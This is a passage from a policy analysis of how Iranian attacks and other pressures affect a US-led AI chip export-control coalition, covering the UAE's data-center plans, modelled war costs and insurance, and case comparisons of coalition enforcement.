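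The UAE responded by redesigning the campus, according to six people who spoke to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Instead of a single 26-square-kilometer site, the project will now probably be a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Construction of the first phase was expected to continue with some extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported good progress.

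Spreading the campus across several sites would make it harder to destroy but also harder to inspect. An official would have to visit each location instead of watching a single five-gigawatt site, and some of the sites would be inside mountains and hold military data that the UAE would be reluctant to show anyone.

The UAE also drew closer to Washington. It carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, Hindustan Times reported. The Commerce Department cited this support as one reason for the July chip exemption, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

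This is the best recent case for the view that pressure holds a coalition together. It also fits the condition that leaving would not relieve the pressure. Iran was attacking Gulf states that hosted American forces, and the UAE would still have hosted them at Al Dhafra air base if it had left Pax Silica. American missile defenses and chips were also both worth more to the UAE during the war than before it.

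But closer ties did not bring stricter enforcement. The year before, Commerce Department staff had advised against relaxing controls on the UAE because China might obtain American technology there, according to a Politico report relayed by the Russian portal Mail.ru. They cited G42's insecure systems and its use of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, but senior officials overrode them. Core42's chief executive says the company will keep all its security measures, including physical checks against diversion and controls on who can log in. If he is right, the exemption may do no harm, but the United States gave up a regular opportunity to check this as a reward for help in an unrelated war.

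In late November, Iran's top national security official, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened the data centers that American companies are building in the Gulf if Trump resumed military action. In *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, Stephen N R (2026) doubts Rezaei's claim that an attack could cause a crisis worse than 1929, since most American AI infrastructure is elsewhere. But a smaller attack could still seriously damage the Gulf's own plans.

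### What war does to a data center's value

Investors can leave a host country even if its government stays loyal to the coalition. In their main comparison, which leaves out the war, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a 100-megawatt data center is worth about 3.5% more in the UAE than in the United States. They then considered two war scenarios.

| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in construction | 6 months | 1 year |
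| Increase in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
| Returns in the UAE compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

For a center worth about $10 billion in the United States, the gaps are roughly $170 million and $780 million. In the long war, the UAE falls from first to sixth among the ten countries in the model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call these estimates highly uncertain because good data on the war's effects is scarce.

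Insurance could cost more than either scenario assumes. By one cited estimate, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage, and insurers also reduced the amount they would cover. If that is an annual price, it is five times the rate in the long-war scenario. At Aolani's price of about $70,000 per Blackwell chip, the roughly 50,000 chips in a 100-megawatt center would cost $3.5 billion. Insuring them fully would then cost $175 million a year, or nearly a month's revenue. Owners would probably insure less, and the price should fall if the peace holds.

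The long war would reduce a UAE center's value from 3.5% above that of an American center to 7.8% below it, a surprisingly modest loss of about 11%. In the same model, a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a center's value. If a fall has a similar effect, a coalition rule that cost operators 5% of their revenue would do about three-quarters as much harm as a long war. That comparison should make coalition designers careful about expensive rules, but it also suggests that the model leaves out some of war's effects. For example, a customer whose data AWS could not recover may never rent in the Gulf again, even if insurance pays for the damage.

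### Effects on investment, membership and enforcement

The hypotheses are hard to compare because the same pressure can reduce investment, leave membership unchanged and weaken enforcement.

| Case | Investment | Membership | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline sanctions, 1982 | The pipeline went ahead | No exits from CoCom | Allies openly defied the ban |
| SWIFT, 2018 | The EU's substitute channel failed | No change in alliances | SWIFT complied against EU policy |
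| Draft letter, 2026 | No known effect | No known effect | No known effect |
| November rule, 2026 | Paused loans and expected delays | No known exits | Promises, mostly untested |
| Chinese retaliation, 2016–2025 | Heavy losses for some companies | No exits from the American side | South Korea and the Netherlands made concessions |
| Iranian attacks, 2026 | Lasting damage to AWS; Stargate's first phase continued | The UAE signed a further declaration | The United States relaxed its licensing |

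No member left in any of these cases, which counts against the prediction that pressure drives members out. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the groups asked little of their members, and a government has no reason to resign from a group whose demands it can ignore. The cases also involve mostly close American allies, which had other reasons to stay.

The prediction of lax enforcement is much more accurate. When a rule hurt important companies, governments defied it, suspended it or left the checking to someone else. The exception is SWIFT, a company that could not risk offending the United States and so enforced a policy its governments opposed. Commitments did deepen after the attacks on the Gulf, but through military help, chips and investment rather than stricter control of customers. A coalition that wants enforcement to survive a crisis should therefore monitor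 how operators handle particular accounts, which will reveal more than the membership list.

Only the two older disputes and the Chinese retaliation are old enough to judge with much confidence, and Nexperia is recent even among those. The first real test of the November rule comes on February 17, 2027, when operators that already serve Chinese companies need a license to continue. If large tenants in Johor lose their chips and Malaysia helps keep them out, the rule will have changed practice as well as official statements. If the same data halls stay full under new company names, the burdens of membership will have kept the rule from working. G42's deadline follows on April 6, and a new war with Iran could come before either date.
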